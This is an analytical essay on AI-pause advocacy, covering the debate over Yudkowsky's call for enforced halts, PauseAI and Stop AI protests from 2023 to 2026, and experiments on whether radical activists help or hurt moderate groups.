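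Few AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe near 99 percent. In a 2023 survey cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Most thought the chance was smaller. A commenter who worked on AI also objected to Yudkowsky's picture of researchers who expect a catastrophe and carry on regardless, writing that people in the field carried on because they did not believe his predictions.

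Yudkowsky's defenders answered that a much lower probability would be enough. His colleague Rob Bensinger thought that even a 15 percent risk should make people far more afraid of AI than of nuclear war, and another commenter asked the critics to do the arithmetic.

Suppose that a nuclear war would kill half of humanity and a superhuman AI would kill everyone. If we count only people alive today, the airstrike policy saves lives on average when the drop in the chance of extinction is more than half the rise in the chance of nuclear war. Someone who thinks the policy would cut the risk of extinction from 15 percent to 5 percent should therefore accept up to 20 percentage points of extra nuclear risk, while someone who thinks it would only cut the risk from 99 percent to 98 should accept no more than 2.

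So near-certainty of doom is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify threatening airstrikes. The chance that the threat would work and the chance that it would start a war matter just as much, and the critic who called the plan insane asked Bensinger for both estimates. My example counts only present lives. People who also care about future generations should accept a higher risk of nuclear war, because humanity could recover from one but not from extinction.

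### Would the threat work?

Another critic on the forum imagined the roles reversed, with China suddenly convinced of the danger and threatening to bomb Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantled OpenAI within six months. The critic put the chance that Americans would obey at under 1 percent, because they would suspect a bluff and fear further ultimatums if they gave in. They would probably speed up their AI research and hide the data centers instead, and China would then have to back down or start a war between nuclear powers.

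Yudkowsky had a broad alliance in mind, which is harder to defy than a single country. The critic replied that if most governments were frightened enough to risk nuclear war, they could also cut off a holdout's supply of chips, impose sanctions and spend billions on safety research, all less dangerous than bombing. A defender agreed that diplomacy and sanctions would come first, and thought smaller countries might give in. Both sides expected airstrikes to be rare in a world that took the danger seriously, but they disagreed about what to do if everything else failed against a country with nuclear weapons.

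Defenders also compared the plan with how governments treat other weapons of mass destruction. One argued that if a country stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention and flagrantly ignored its rules, the members might well respond, possibly with force. Another imagined the United States developing a virus that kills everyone it infects, while promising that it would harm only terrorists, and argued that other countries could surely attack the laboratory once diplomacy had failed. The comparison is persuasive to readers who already believe that a large training run is as dangerous as such a virus. Most of Yudkowsky's critics did not believe this, so the comparison could not settle their main disagreement with him.

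The historical precedents are weaker than they look. A forum commenter cited Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria alongside Osirak and noted that neither attack had led to a full war. Somebody replied that in both cases a nuclear power was attacking a country without nuclear weapons. A commenter under a copy of the TIME essay objected that the attack on Osirak was unlawful and that no treaty had authorized it, while Yudkowsky wanted governments to sign an agreement to carry out such attacks. Governments had never signed anything like that to stop nuclear proliferation, yet nuclear weapons spread less than many experts had feared.

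### Predictions on the forums

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum also debated how the essay would affect others who warned about AI. The commenter who expected a loss of credibility thought that the demand would fail and that working with people who took safety seriously but wanted to use AI to improve the world would then be harder. Another replied that the early reaction on Twitter seemed fine and that friends outside the movement were already worried. Many TIME readers had heard of ChatGPT by then, and it took little to convince them that a powerful technology nobody understands could be dangerous.

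One commenter said the answer depends on whose support the moderates need. An essay that infuriates the AI companies does harm if moderates mainly need to stay friendly with them, but it could help moderates who want governments to slow the companies down, by alarming voters and security officials. The same commenter worried that if several years passed without a disaster, people might ignore the next warning.

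The commenter who expected moderates to benefit also cited an informal test from the same thread. Another forum member had sent the essay to four friends, none of whom worked on AI, belonged to the effective altruism movement or lived near San Francisco. One friend found it hard to understand why an AI would want to kill everyone, but trusted the experts who were worried and favored drastically slowing AI development until the right safety measures were in place. Another agreed that safeguards made sense but found the essay "overwrought" and thought its argument was missing steps.

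A supporter of the pause letter would have hoped for these two reactions. Both friends wanted something milder than Yudkowsky had asked for, and the one who disliked his tone did not reject the concern. But four friends of a forum member are a tiny and unusual sample. They may have been polite, although the forum member doubted it, having discussed AI risk with only one of them before. More importantly, nobody gave the pause letter alone to four similar people, so the test cannot show whether Yudkowsky's extremity made a difference or any article about the danger would have had the same effect.

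A LessWrong member suggested another way the essay could help. Many people on the technology site Hacker News suspected that the pause letter was a trick by companies that were losing the AI race and wanted the leaders to stop. It was hard to suspect Yudkowsky of this, because he wanted everyone to stop for good. The member liked the essay and still planned to sign the letter, so in at least one case the radical demand did not draw support away from the moderate one.

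Even some of Yudkowsky's allies regretted his wording. A blogger who shared most of his fears would have asked for the same international ban but left out the two most quoted sentences, on airstrikes and nuclear risk. Others thought that without those sentences the debate would have stalled on how to enforce the ban. If the blogger was right, any harm to the moderates came more from those two sentences than from the demand for a permanent halt.

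### The 2025 book

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adding much of what was missing from the essay. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that engineers grow an AI more than they design it, by adjusting billions of numbers whose meaning they do not understand, so they cannot choose what it will want. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for finding energy-rich food, but it gave us a taste for sweetness, which we now satisfy with sweeteners that contain no energy. Training an AI to please people could likewise leave it with desires that have little to do with our welfare. It could harm us without hating us, just as humans destroy orangutans' forests without hating orangutans.

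Yudkowsky still calls for force. On the book's website, he and Soares write in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* that no leader who understood the danger would want to build a superhuman AI, but that military action may be necessary against a leader who doesn't understand it. They cite as a precedent the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025, another attack on a country without nuclear weapons.

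Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute, turned the idea into a detailed draft agreement. Its limits are in some ways stricter than Yudkowsky's original demand, which contained no numbers.

| | Pause letter, 2023 | Yudkowsky's essay, 2023 | Draft agreement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | At least six months | Indefinite | Until superhuman AI is safe to build, potentially decades |
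| Limit on training | Nothing more powerful than GPT-4 | A ceiling that falls over time | Nothing above 10²⁴ calculations, and official approval above 10²² |
| Chips | Tracking of large concentrations | Tracking of all GPUs and closure of large clusters | No more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth) outside monitored sites |
| Leadership | AI companies, or governments if they refuse | An alliance of countries | A coalition led by the United States and China |

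The draft also rests on a weaker premise than the claim in the book's title. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, because regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This is a good answer to people who reject a halt because they doubt that doom is certain, but a less good one to the critics of 2023 who mainly objected to bombing a nuclear power.

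Reviewers disagreed about the book much as forum members had about the essay. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* dismisses it as "a daisy chain of thought experiments". Lawfare's reviewer found the writing persuasive but the thesis unproven, since nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system. A sympathetic reviewer on LessWrong, in *Book Review*, wanted only to add "probably" before "dies".

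The argument over tactics had not ended either. In his *Book Review* (2025), Scott Alexander observed that each camp believed its own message was also the better publicity. Moderates thought caution kept academics, companies and officials willing to listen. Yudkowsky's institute thought the public was tired of carefully tested phrases and might rise up against AI if somebody stated the danger plainly.

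## PauseAI's demands and its protests

Yudkowsky's essay left worried readers with no group to join until Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI. Meindertsma was 31, lived in Utrecht and ran the software company Ontola. He had been preoccupied with the dangers of AI since hearing a talk by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 he grew so afraid that he eventually stopped going to work. Meaker (2023) reported in the WIRED profile *Safety First* that Meindertsma cried every other day and felt that each goodbye to his parents might be the last.

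Meindertsma opened a group on the chat service Discord and told Volpicelli that he wanted to get people to act, for example by contacting their politicians. Most of the early members worked in technology or had a background in AI safety. The five who stood outside Microsoft's office in Brussels included a robotics student and an employee of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch foundation concerned with threats to human survival. Many signers of the pause letter came from similar circles, so outsiders had some reason to see them and PauseAI as one movement.

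The moderates' letter also inspired protesters who had never met Meindertsma. The organizers of the first protest in San Francisco named it as their inspiration in *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023). Holly Elmore, who founded the separate organization PauseAI US, writes in Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore* that she saw a role for herself after the letter came out.

### From a summit to an indefinite pause

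In May 2023 PauseAI wanted governments to hold a summit on the risks of AI and to pause its development until they were sufficiently prepared. PauseAI argued in its Brussels press release that governments had to impose the pause because no company would stop voluntarily and lose ground to its competitors. Countries also compete, and none wants to stop first, so the pause had to be international, and a summit was the way to arrange it.

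The pause letter had named governments only as a fallback. Two months later PauseAI started with them.

On 7 June the British government announced that it would host a summit. PauseAI can't claim much credit, since members of the European Parliament had called for an international conference in April, before the group's first protest. With a summit now planned, PauseAI concentrated on its other request, a pause. On 29 June PauseAI (2023) urged Prime Minister Rishi Sunak to pause AI development in Britain without waiting for the summit, because a national pause would set a precedent. That fits awkwardly with the argument from Brussels that countries have good reasons not to go first. In July PauseAI (2023) wanted a treaty through the United Nations Security Council. By November PauseAI (2023) was calling for an "immediate and indefinite pause" on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems,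 with rules and hardware restrictions that would apply before a training run starts.

| | Pause letter | PauseAI in 2023 | Yudkowsky's essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should impose the halt | Companies, or governments if they refuse | Governments | Governments |
| Duration | At least six months | Until the world is prepared; "indefinite" by November | Indefinite |
| Systems affected | New ones more powerful than GPT-4 | New ones more powerful than GPT-4; later all new frontier systems | All large training runs, with large clusters closed |
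| International agreement | No treaty requested | A summit, then a treaty | Immediate agreements |
| Response to a country that refuses | No proposal | No force mentioned in the Brussels and Bletchley press releases | Airstrikes if necessary |
| Main danger | A mixed list, including loss of control | Human extinction | Human extinction |

PauseAI agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger and, increasingly, about how long a pause should last, but it disagreed with him about the use of force. It also did not object to existing AI products. According to its values page, volunteers use AI to translate the group's website.

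PauseAI combined the pause letter's call for a halt with the extinction statement's warning. The extinction statement had left out the call for a pause, which Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) called "that contentious pause business". PauseAI quoted both texts in its autumn press releases and used the extinction statement to criticize the company heads who had signed it. In October, PauseAI (2023) argued that if they sign statements that AI could kill everyone, they should also show that they would prefer not to build it.

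The protesters themselves sometimes linked the letter to Yudkowsky. The online announcement of the first London protest quoted his prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and, a few lines later, the letter's request for a six-month pause. This could have supported the view that the letter was a polite version of his essay.

### The protests from May to November 2023

PauseAI lists fourteen protests for 2023, two of which it marks as not officially its own. These are the main ones:

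| Date | Place | Occasion and details |
|---|---|---|
| 19–22 May | Google DeepMind, London | Organizers hoped for up to 30 people; two of the four days were outside an effective altruism conference |
| 20 May | OpenAI, San Francisco | Start of a three-day picket for an international summit |
| 23 May | Microsoft, Brussels | Five protesters during a Microsoft event on AI |
| 24 May | University College London | A talk by Sam Altman; not officially PauseAI's protest |
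| 3 June | UN headquarters, New York | Candlelit vigil asking governments for a summit |
| 8 June | Parliament Square, London | First of several London protests aimed at the British government |
| 16 June | Convention center, Melbourne | Another talk by Altman |
| 29 June | Office for AI, London | Call for Britain to pause first |
| 18 July | Foreign Office, London | The UN Security Council's first meeting on AI |
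| 21 October | Cities in at least six countries, by the announcements | Call for a ban on superintelligent AI before the summit |
| 1 November | Bletchley Park | Opening day of the AI Safety Summit |

The protests were polite. Outside DeepMind, Joseph Miller and Alistair Stewart set up a table and a banner and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies, according to Westminster Extra's *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*. PauseAI chose Microsoft for one protest because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and the group thought it was well placed to support a pause.

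The October protest was supposed to be the largest ever for a moratorium on AI "by a wide margin". PauseAI's press release named eight countries, including Israel and Germany, while the forum post *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* mentioned seven locations in six countries. Both appeared before the protest, so they show its planned scale but can't confirm how many people came.

At Bletchley the protesters never got near the delegates. Rowley (2023), in *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, described high metal fences, heavy rain and police on bicycles, on horseback and on foot. The placards read "Don't race if you don't know how to steer". One protester, Kabir Kumar, wanted his eight-year-old sister to reach adulthood, and speculated that a superhuman AI might bring about a nuclear winter to cool its servers. His remark about the servers was easier to ridicule than the placards'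 call for caution, and the organizers could not stop a reporter from printing both.

### Why the group kept to lawful methods

Everyone who joins a PauseAI protest accepts the group's code of conduct. The page for the Brussels protest already linked to it. Participants promise to avoid physical and verbal aggression, to cooperate with the police within limits and to obey every applicable law. The last promise rules out civil disobedience, such as sitting down in a company's doorway and refusing to leave.

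The reasons are mostly about reputation. The code describes violence as "the quickest way to undermine our message". On its values page, PauseAI tells volunteers that because people often dismiss their concerns as crazy, they need to be "extra careful to not look crazy" and should mention how many of them have technical backgrounds. Temperament may also have mattered. Elmore said on a podcast that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

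A vigil is a bolder step than signing a letter, but it is among the mildest things a protest group can do. PauseAI was radical because of its agenda. Matt Clifford, who organized the Bletchley summit for Sunak, said a pause "would be premature" and that he did not expect hard controls to come from the meeting. A government adviser with those views was not going to recommend an indefinite halt.

Ordinary people may have found the group less extreme. PauseAI cited an American survey in which more than 60 percent favored a pause. Elmore relied on similar polls, but one, from August 2023, found 58 percent in favor of a six-month pause, which was the letter's demand. People who support a six-month pause may not want a halt with no end date.

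PauseAI tried to look reasonable, which probably reduced any effect it had as a radical flank, whether helpful or harmful. Its protesters handed out brownies and obeyed the police, so the pause letter's signers gained little from the contrast and lost little if somebody confused them with the protesters. PauseAI's demand for an indefinite halt was probably the main thing that could have made the moderates look either milder or more extreme.

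### How visible were such small protests?

PauseAI got a lot of press for its size. Politico and Euronews covered its five-person protest in Brussels, and WIRED profiled Meindertsma a few months later. He had arranged to meet a European Commission official on the day of the protest, but the meeting was postponed.

The coverage was friendly but amused. Volpicelli called the Brussels demonstration "puny", and Meaker wrote of "modest protests" and a small band of followers. Both also cited more moderate figures to lend PauseAI credibility. Volpicelli wrote that its goals "already have influential proponents", including Musk and members of the European Parliament. Meaker described the idea of extinction as extreme but gaining ground, and cited Hinton's departure from Google and the company heads who had signed the extinction statement. She presented Meindertsma as an example of how such warnings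 trickle down through society.

Both journalists presented some protesters as less eccentric than they seemed because famous people agreed with them. In a radical flank effect, the protesters would instead affect how people saw the famous signers, and neither journalist suggested that this had happened.

The protest at University College London on 24 May is the best evidence that the protests were visible. Altman was on a world tour and had met Sunak the day before, so reporters already wanted stories about AI. The protest made headlines on BBC News, according to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023), a report from another group that wants AI development to stop, and many other outlets covered it. It took place six days before the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, so if people had any protest in mind when they read the statement, it was probably this one. But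 PauseAI does not count it as an official PauseAI protest, and viewers would have had to connect some students and activists outside a lecture hall with a statement signed by Altman, who was speaking inside.

Also in 2023, a researcher who had taken part in AI protests was more hopeful about small groups. The researcher compared AI protests with Europe's protests against genetically modified crops and concluded that small numbers alone do not make a campaign fail. In the late 1990s, activists dressed as superheroes took over the headquarters of the seed company Monsanto, and others protested naked at the World Food Summit. The researcher found no crowds of tens of thousands, yet supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their products, several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, and approvals of new crops stopped for some years.

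The comparison supports that much, but the opponents of modified crops had advantages that PauseAI lacked. They had allies in government, especially in the Green parties, and their campaign coincided with the alarm over mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. In 2023 few policymakers saw AI as a threat to human survival, and the researcher could not say whether any of them supported a pause. The stunts are also a poor match, because PauseAI's code would not have allowed members to occupy an office.

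In 2023 PauseAI was visible to journalists who covered AI and to some officials, but much less visible to everyone else. Any influence it had on the extinction statement must have come through those few journalists and officials, or through news coverage of a protest that wasn't officially its own.

### What PauseAI's leaders thought about being a radical flank

Some people in PauseAI liked the idea. In October 2023 Stewart told Foot (2023), in *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*, that the British government seemed to be taking AI seriously compared with other governments. He then described the protesters' role as almost any radical flank might: "Our job as protesters is to be saying we are not doing enough."

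Elmore made the fullest argument that year. She distinguished an inside game, in which people work with companies and governments, from an outside game of public pressure. People in AI safety had nearly always played the inside game. She reasoned that if somebody loudly demands an indefinite global halt, the Overton window moves in that direction, and the insiders' proposals look more moderate and less controversial. A company that faces public pressure also has more reason to let outside experts test its systems.

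Her main evidence came from animal advocacy, where she had worked before. Activists there break into farms at night to film the animals, and in her experience this makes it easier for "the reasonable ones" to get a hearing. She noted that one animal charity was campaigning against the meat producer Tyson Foods while another was celebrating the company's investment in a meat-substitute startup. The example shows that a company can deal with one group while another attacks it, but not that the attack caused the investment. Tyson may simply have hoped for a profit.

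Elmore also addressed the objection that outsiders would think less of everyone who worried about AI because of the protesters. Many people had raised it with her since April 2023, usually because they feared that AI companies would stop cooperating. She thought the danger had been greater when the field was tiny, and that it shrank as more people formed their own opinions about AI. She worried more about politics, writing that if Donald Trump said "Pause AI", his opponents would reject the phrase overnight.

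PauseAI's international leadership has since rejected the role of radical. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), da Rui and Fournes borrow a scheme from the activist Bill Moyer, who thought that a lasting movement needs citizens, reformers, change agents and rebels. They see PauseAI as a change agent, which organizes ordinary people so that politicians have a reason to listen to the reformers. They admit that most readers would probably take the group for a rebel because it protests, but they say it uses protests to show how many people care. They believe the movement needs radicals who stretch the Overton window, but think PauseAI would lose its credibility if people mistook it for one of them.

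Fournes runs PauseAI and Elmore runs PauseAI US, so the difference between them is not simply a change of mind. But by 2026 PauseAI had a practical reason to disown the role, because another group had taken it on.

### Stop AI

The activists Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI but wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI forbids. In 2024 they started Stop AI in San Francisco, according to the journalist Farahn Morgan (2026) in the magazine UnHerd. Reichstadter had earlier spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

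Stop AI went further than PauseAI in its demands and tactics. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* quotes its members as wanting the American government to shut down OpenAI, close every other company that was building AGI and ban AGI permanently. They blocked the entrances of office buildings and chained doors shut. Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reports that police arrested three of them for trespassing at a sit-in outside OpenAI. They welcomed the prospect of a trial because a jury would have to hear about the danger of extinction. In November 2025, an investigator for their public defender walked on stage during one of Altman's public appearances and served him with a subpoena.

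The hunger strikes of 2025 grew out of the same impatience, although Stop AI as a group did not organize them. Reichstadter had left the group in August after internal disputes. On 1 September he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, living on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began a week-long strike outside DeepMind in London. Denys Sheremet, who had dropped out of a master's degree in AI, told Dazed that he joined in because he had decided that the main problem was the companies' race, not a technical one.

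Trazzi had interviewed Elmore for his podcast, The Inside View, and the episode, *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, has a section on why PauseAI does not advocate disruption. The reasons evidently did not convince him. He told Transformer that a short PauseAI protest had led him to conclude that one day outside an office puts no pressure on anybody, and that protesters have to come back daily and be "actually annoying". The strikes got plenty of press coverage, but neither company responded.

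Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted to talk less about extinction because very frightened people tend to shut down. Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting in November 2025, according to Farahn Morgan, and later hit Hall several times when Hall refused him access to the group's money. Hall recalled Kirchner saying "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Stop AI expelled Kirchner, who then disappeared, and one of its members warned the police that he might be a danger to people at AI companies. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Stop AI's members said they knew of no specific threat, and three months later Kirchner was still missing.

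PauseAI condemned Kirchner and said it "has no affiliation with him or his organization". Gupta recommends that moderates dissociate themselves this clearly, and PauseAI's written ban on lawbreaking made the statement believable. PauseAI had been part of the radical flank in 2023, but compared with Kirchner it was now the moderate faction. Similarly, NOW had been both a reform group and an embarrassment, depending on which groups it was compared with.

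It is less certain whether outsiders distinguished between the two groups. The researcher Anton Leicht had warned two months before the lockdown that a popular movement would expose serious AI safety organizations to association with "perceived crackpot protesters". After the attack on Altman's house in April 2026, Fortune put both groups in one headline, even though both had condemned the attack. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, has described a case that turned out better for moderates. Insulate Britain blocked major roads and was widely disliked, but its protests drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then made progress on the issue.

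None of this can have affected the pause letter or the extinction statement when they came out, because Stop AI did not exist yet, but it does bear on how people remember them. Anyone who now remembers the protesters of 2023 as blockaders and hunger strikers is thinking of people some of whom broke with PauseAI because they found it too tame.

### PauseAI in 2026

PauseAI has grown, but it started very small. TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024) reported that its supporters protested in thirteen countries in May 2024. A protest at DeepMind in June 2025, which the group's history page describes as its biggest until then, drew a few dozen people. By 2026 da Rui and Fournes were reporting thousands of supporters and volunteers in more than 15 countries. The group had spent less than $600,000 in three years, and its money was due to run out in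 October.

At the end of February 2026 PauseAI marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new British group co-founded by Frieda Lurken, who also helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion. The march had about 300 people at its peak and 500 over the whole day by Pull the Plug's count, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. Da Rui and Fournes call it the largest AI safety protest up to then, but many of the marchers had concerns other than extinction. Illustrators complained that AI companies were using their work, and others worried about data centers and their water use. In March nearly 200 people, including PauseAI members, marched past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). On 21 November a PauseAI rally for a moratorium drew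 around 1,000 people, according to Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026).

Some of the moderates of 2023 have since worked with PauseAI. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the speakers at PauseAI's February 2026 conference in the European Parliament included Stuart Russell, who had helped with the pause letter, and Risto Uuk, who leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute. AI had become a far bigger political subject by then, and PauseAI had been courting politicians since its first month, so their participation doesn't show that Stop AI made PauseAI more respectable.

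PauseAI's central demand has also become less unusual. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists a nurses' union, the Women's March and the consumer group Public Citizen among the partners for a national walkout in the United States on 20 October 2026, under the slogan "Freeze AI Now".

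## Radical demands and radical tactics in experiments

We can't observe 2023 without Yudkowsky's essay, but psychologists can run a small version of that comparison with invented groups. They give everyone the same description of a moderate group, vary what people read about another group beforehand, and check whether opinions of the moderates change. Haines could only infer the effect from donations and new laws.

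Most of these experiments concern the climate or animals, and none described here concerns human extinction. But some of them separate what radicals demand from what they do, and that distinction matters a great deal for 2023.

### Four versions of a radical group

Simpson and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, 1,656 of them in a study of the climate movement. Each participant in that study first read one of four randomly assigned descriptions of a group called Climate Action Today. The group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

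Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group, Global Warming Warning, which educated the public, lobbied governments and held peaceful demonstrations. Any reliable difference in how people rated this group therefore had to come from what they had read about the other group.

The animal rights experiment, with 1,116 people, worked the same way. The other group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all human use of animals for food. In the radical versions its members blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. These were the average levels of support for the moderates:

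| Other group's tactics | Other group's agenda | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Moderate | Radical | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical | Moderate | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical | Radical | 5.17 | 72.80 |

Radical tactics helped the moderates in both experiments. In the climate study, support for the moderates averaged 73.15 among people who had read about radical tactics and 69.31 among the rest. A radical agenda made no significant difference (P = 0.707), meaning that if agendas had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about seven times in ten.

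Radical agendas and radical tactics both made the radical group less popular. In the animal rights study, the agenda reduced the group's support about twice as much as the tactics did, but only the tactics raised support for the moderates. A radical group's unpopularity is evidently not enough by itself to help its allies.

Republicans and Democrats reacted alike, although one might expect Republicans to lump all climate activists together. The radical tactics also did not reduce support for climate policies in general.

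### How small the effect was

Researchers compare studies that use different scales by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. In the climate study, the difference was 3.84 points and the standard deviation was about 27.8, so the standardized effect was about 0.14. For the animal rights averages, 5.25 and 5.01 with a standard deviation of about 1.7, the effect was also about 0.14.

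Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small, and this one is smaller. If we picked at random one person who read about stone-throwers and one who read about peaceful marchers, the first would support the moderates more strongly about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if what they read made no difference. An organization with millions of potential donors might care about that, but it's too small to notice by talking to a few friends.

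### Did the demand really make no difference?

A result that is not statistically significant does not rule out a real effect. In the climate study, people who read about the radical agenda supported the moderates about half a point more than other participants did, with a margin of error of roughly 2.7 points. The true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about two points to a gain of about three.

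Participants also saw a smaller difference between the agendas than between the tactics. They rated the stone-throwers' tactics 46 points more radical than the marchers', but the one-year deadline only 26 points more radical than the 15-year one. If both kinds of radicalism helped moderates in proportion to how radical they seemed, the radical agenda should have added about two points of support, and the margin of error doesn't rule out an effect that small. The experiment is therefore good evidence that radical tactics can help moderates, but weaker evidence that radical demands cannot, especially demands far more extreme than a deadline for fossil fuels.

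Simpson and colleagues suspect that the general public learns more from a group's actions than from its agenda, since the actions have really happened, while groups word their agendas carefully to look good. Another possible reason is that people often never learn what the radicals want. In July 2023, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026, *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*) asked 250 people about Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that blocked roads and interrupted sports events to stop new oil and gas licences. Although 83 percent had heard of the group, only 17 people could describe its demand with reasonable accuracy.

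Neither reason fits Yudkowsky very well. He had done nothing for a reporter to film, so anyone who heard of his essay probably heard about its demand. He also hadn't worded the demand to make it look good.

### From milder impressions to more support

The experiments also support the explanation that the moderates gained by contrast with the radicals. People rated the moderates' tactics at 14.94 out of 100 for radicalism after reading about radical tactics, compared with 19.14 after reading about moderate ones. They also identified more with the moderates, meaning that they felt more similar to them, and people who identified with the group supported it more.

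Simpson and colleagues measured these steps but did not control them, so the order is partly an assumption. Some participants may have identified with the moderates because they already supported them. The climate study also showed some sign of assimilation. Participants who had read about radical tactics thought the moderates had more support from others, which made these participants more supportive too. Once the researchers accounted for this belief, the remaining effect of the radical tactics was negative. The radicals' bad reputation apparently did hurt the moderates somewhat, but the gains outweighed the harm.

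The way the experiments presented the groups may have decided the result. Participants encountered the radicals and the moderates within minutes of each other, which makes the difference between them easy to see. Simpson and colleagues warn that if more time passes between the two, people may instead carry their impression of the radicals over to the moderates.

Everyone in these experiments first read about another group, either radical or peaceful, but for 2023 we want to compare Yudkowsky's essay with no essay at all. Reading about a second peaceful group may itself change how people see the moderates, for instance by making the cause look more popular.

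### Mixed results in Europe and the United States

Other researchers have found larger effects, or none. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, had 485 people in Britain read an invented newspaper article about two groups protesting against a university that was cutting back on sustainable food. In the versions relevant here, one group, PlanetVeg, protested peacefully, while the other either did the same or harassed passers-by and injured a security guard. Support for PlanetVeg was 3.36 on a seven-point scale when the other group was peaceful and 4.12 when it was violent. This is a standardized effect of 0.50, more than three times as large as the one in the American experiments.

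PlanetVeg also seemed slightly more extreme beside the violent group, which is assimilation, yet support for it rose. People can apparently reward a group for being peaceful without seeing it as milder than before. The participants were also a sympathetic audience, as all but about 7 percent leaned toward environmental concern.

In Dasch and colleagues' American study, which had 455 people and an invented campaign against fracking, the moderates gained only 0.16, which was not statistically significant. With about 150 people in each group, the study was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably. But the estimate is almost the same as Simpson and colleagues', so it hardly contradicts their finding. The gain was clear only among people who already sympathized with the environmental cause. Dasch and colleagues varied tactics, not demands, in both studies, so their results don't show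 whether a radical demand would have had the same effect.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* poses the most serious challenge. It reports an experiment in France with a representative sample of 8,001 people, nearly three times as many as in the two American flank experiments combined. Participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transportation or damage to infrastructure, and were compared with a control group. The more extreme protests reduced support for the activists responsible and did not increase support for a more moderate climate group.

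Chance probably doesn't explain that result. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each version had about 1,600 readers, enough to detect an effect of 0.14 nearly every time. French readers may distinguish less between climate groups, or the moderates' gain may depend on exactly how researchers introduce the two groups. Either way, the result is a reason to doubt that radicals help moderates everywhere.

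Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, gave 1,698 German readers a news report about a protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. When the protesters blocked a street instead of standing in the park beside it, readers' support for their actions fell from 8.0 to 5.9 on an 11-point scale. But feelings toward Fridays for Future, the milder school-strike movement, again did not change, and neither did support for the protesters' demands. The sample was mostly male and left-leaning, but the results were similar in the groups it underrepresented.

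The articles may have changed so little because Germans had already seen many pictures of activists glued to roads and had formed a view of the movement. Nearly a quarter of the people who read about the protest in the park later remembered a blockade. In March 2023, few people had a similar image of those who warn that AI could kill everyone. First impressions can affect opinion more than later ones, so Yudkowsky's essay could have had a larger effect than the German blockade, for better or worse.

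### Before and after a motorway blockade

In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists climbed onto gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, and disrupted traffic for a week. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterward. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Simpson also led the experiments with invented groups, so this study of a real campaign is not an entirely independent confirmation.

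The moderate group was Friends of the Earth, a large environmental charity. The share of people who supported it rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, and support tended to increase most among those whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown the most.

The United Nations climate conference COP27 took place at the same time, which complicates the result. Social Change Lab argued that the conference could not explain the result, because growing awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because people who followed environmental news closely that week may have come across both organizations more often. Awareness of the blockade was not randomly assigned, unlike what people read in an experiment.

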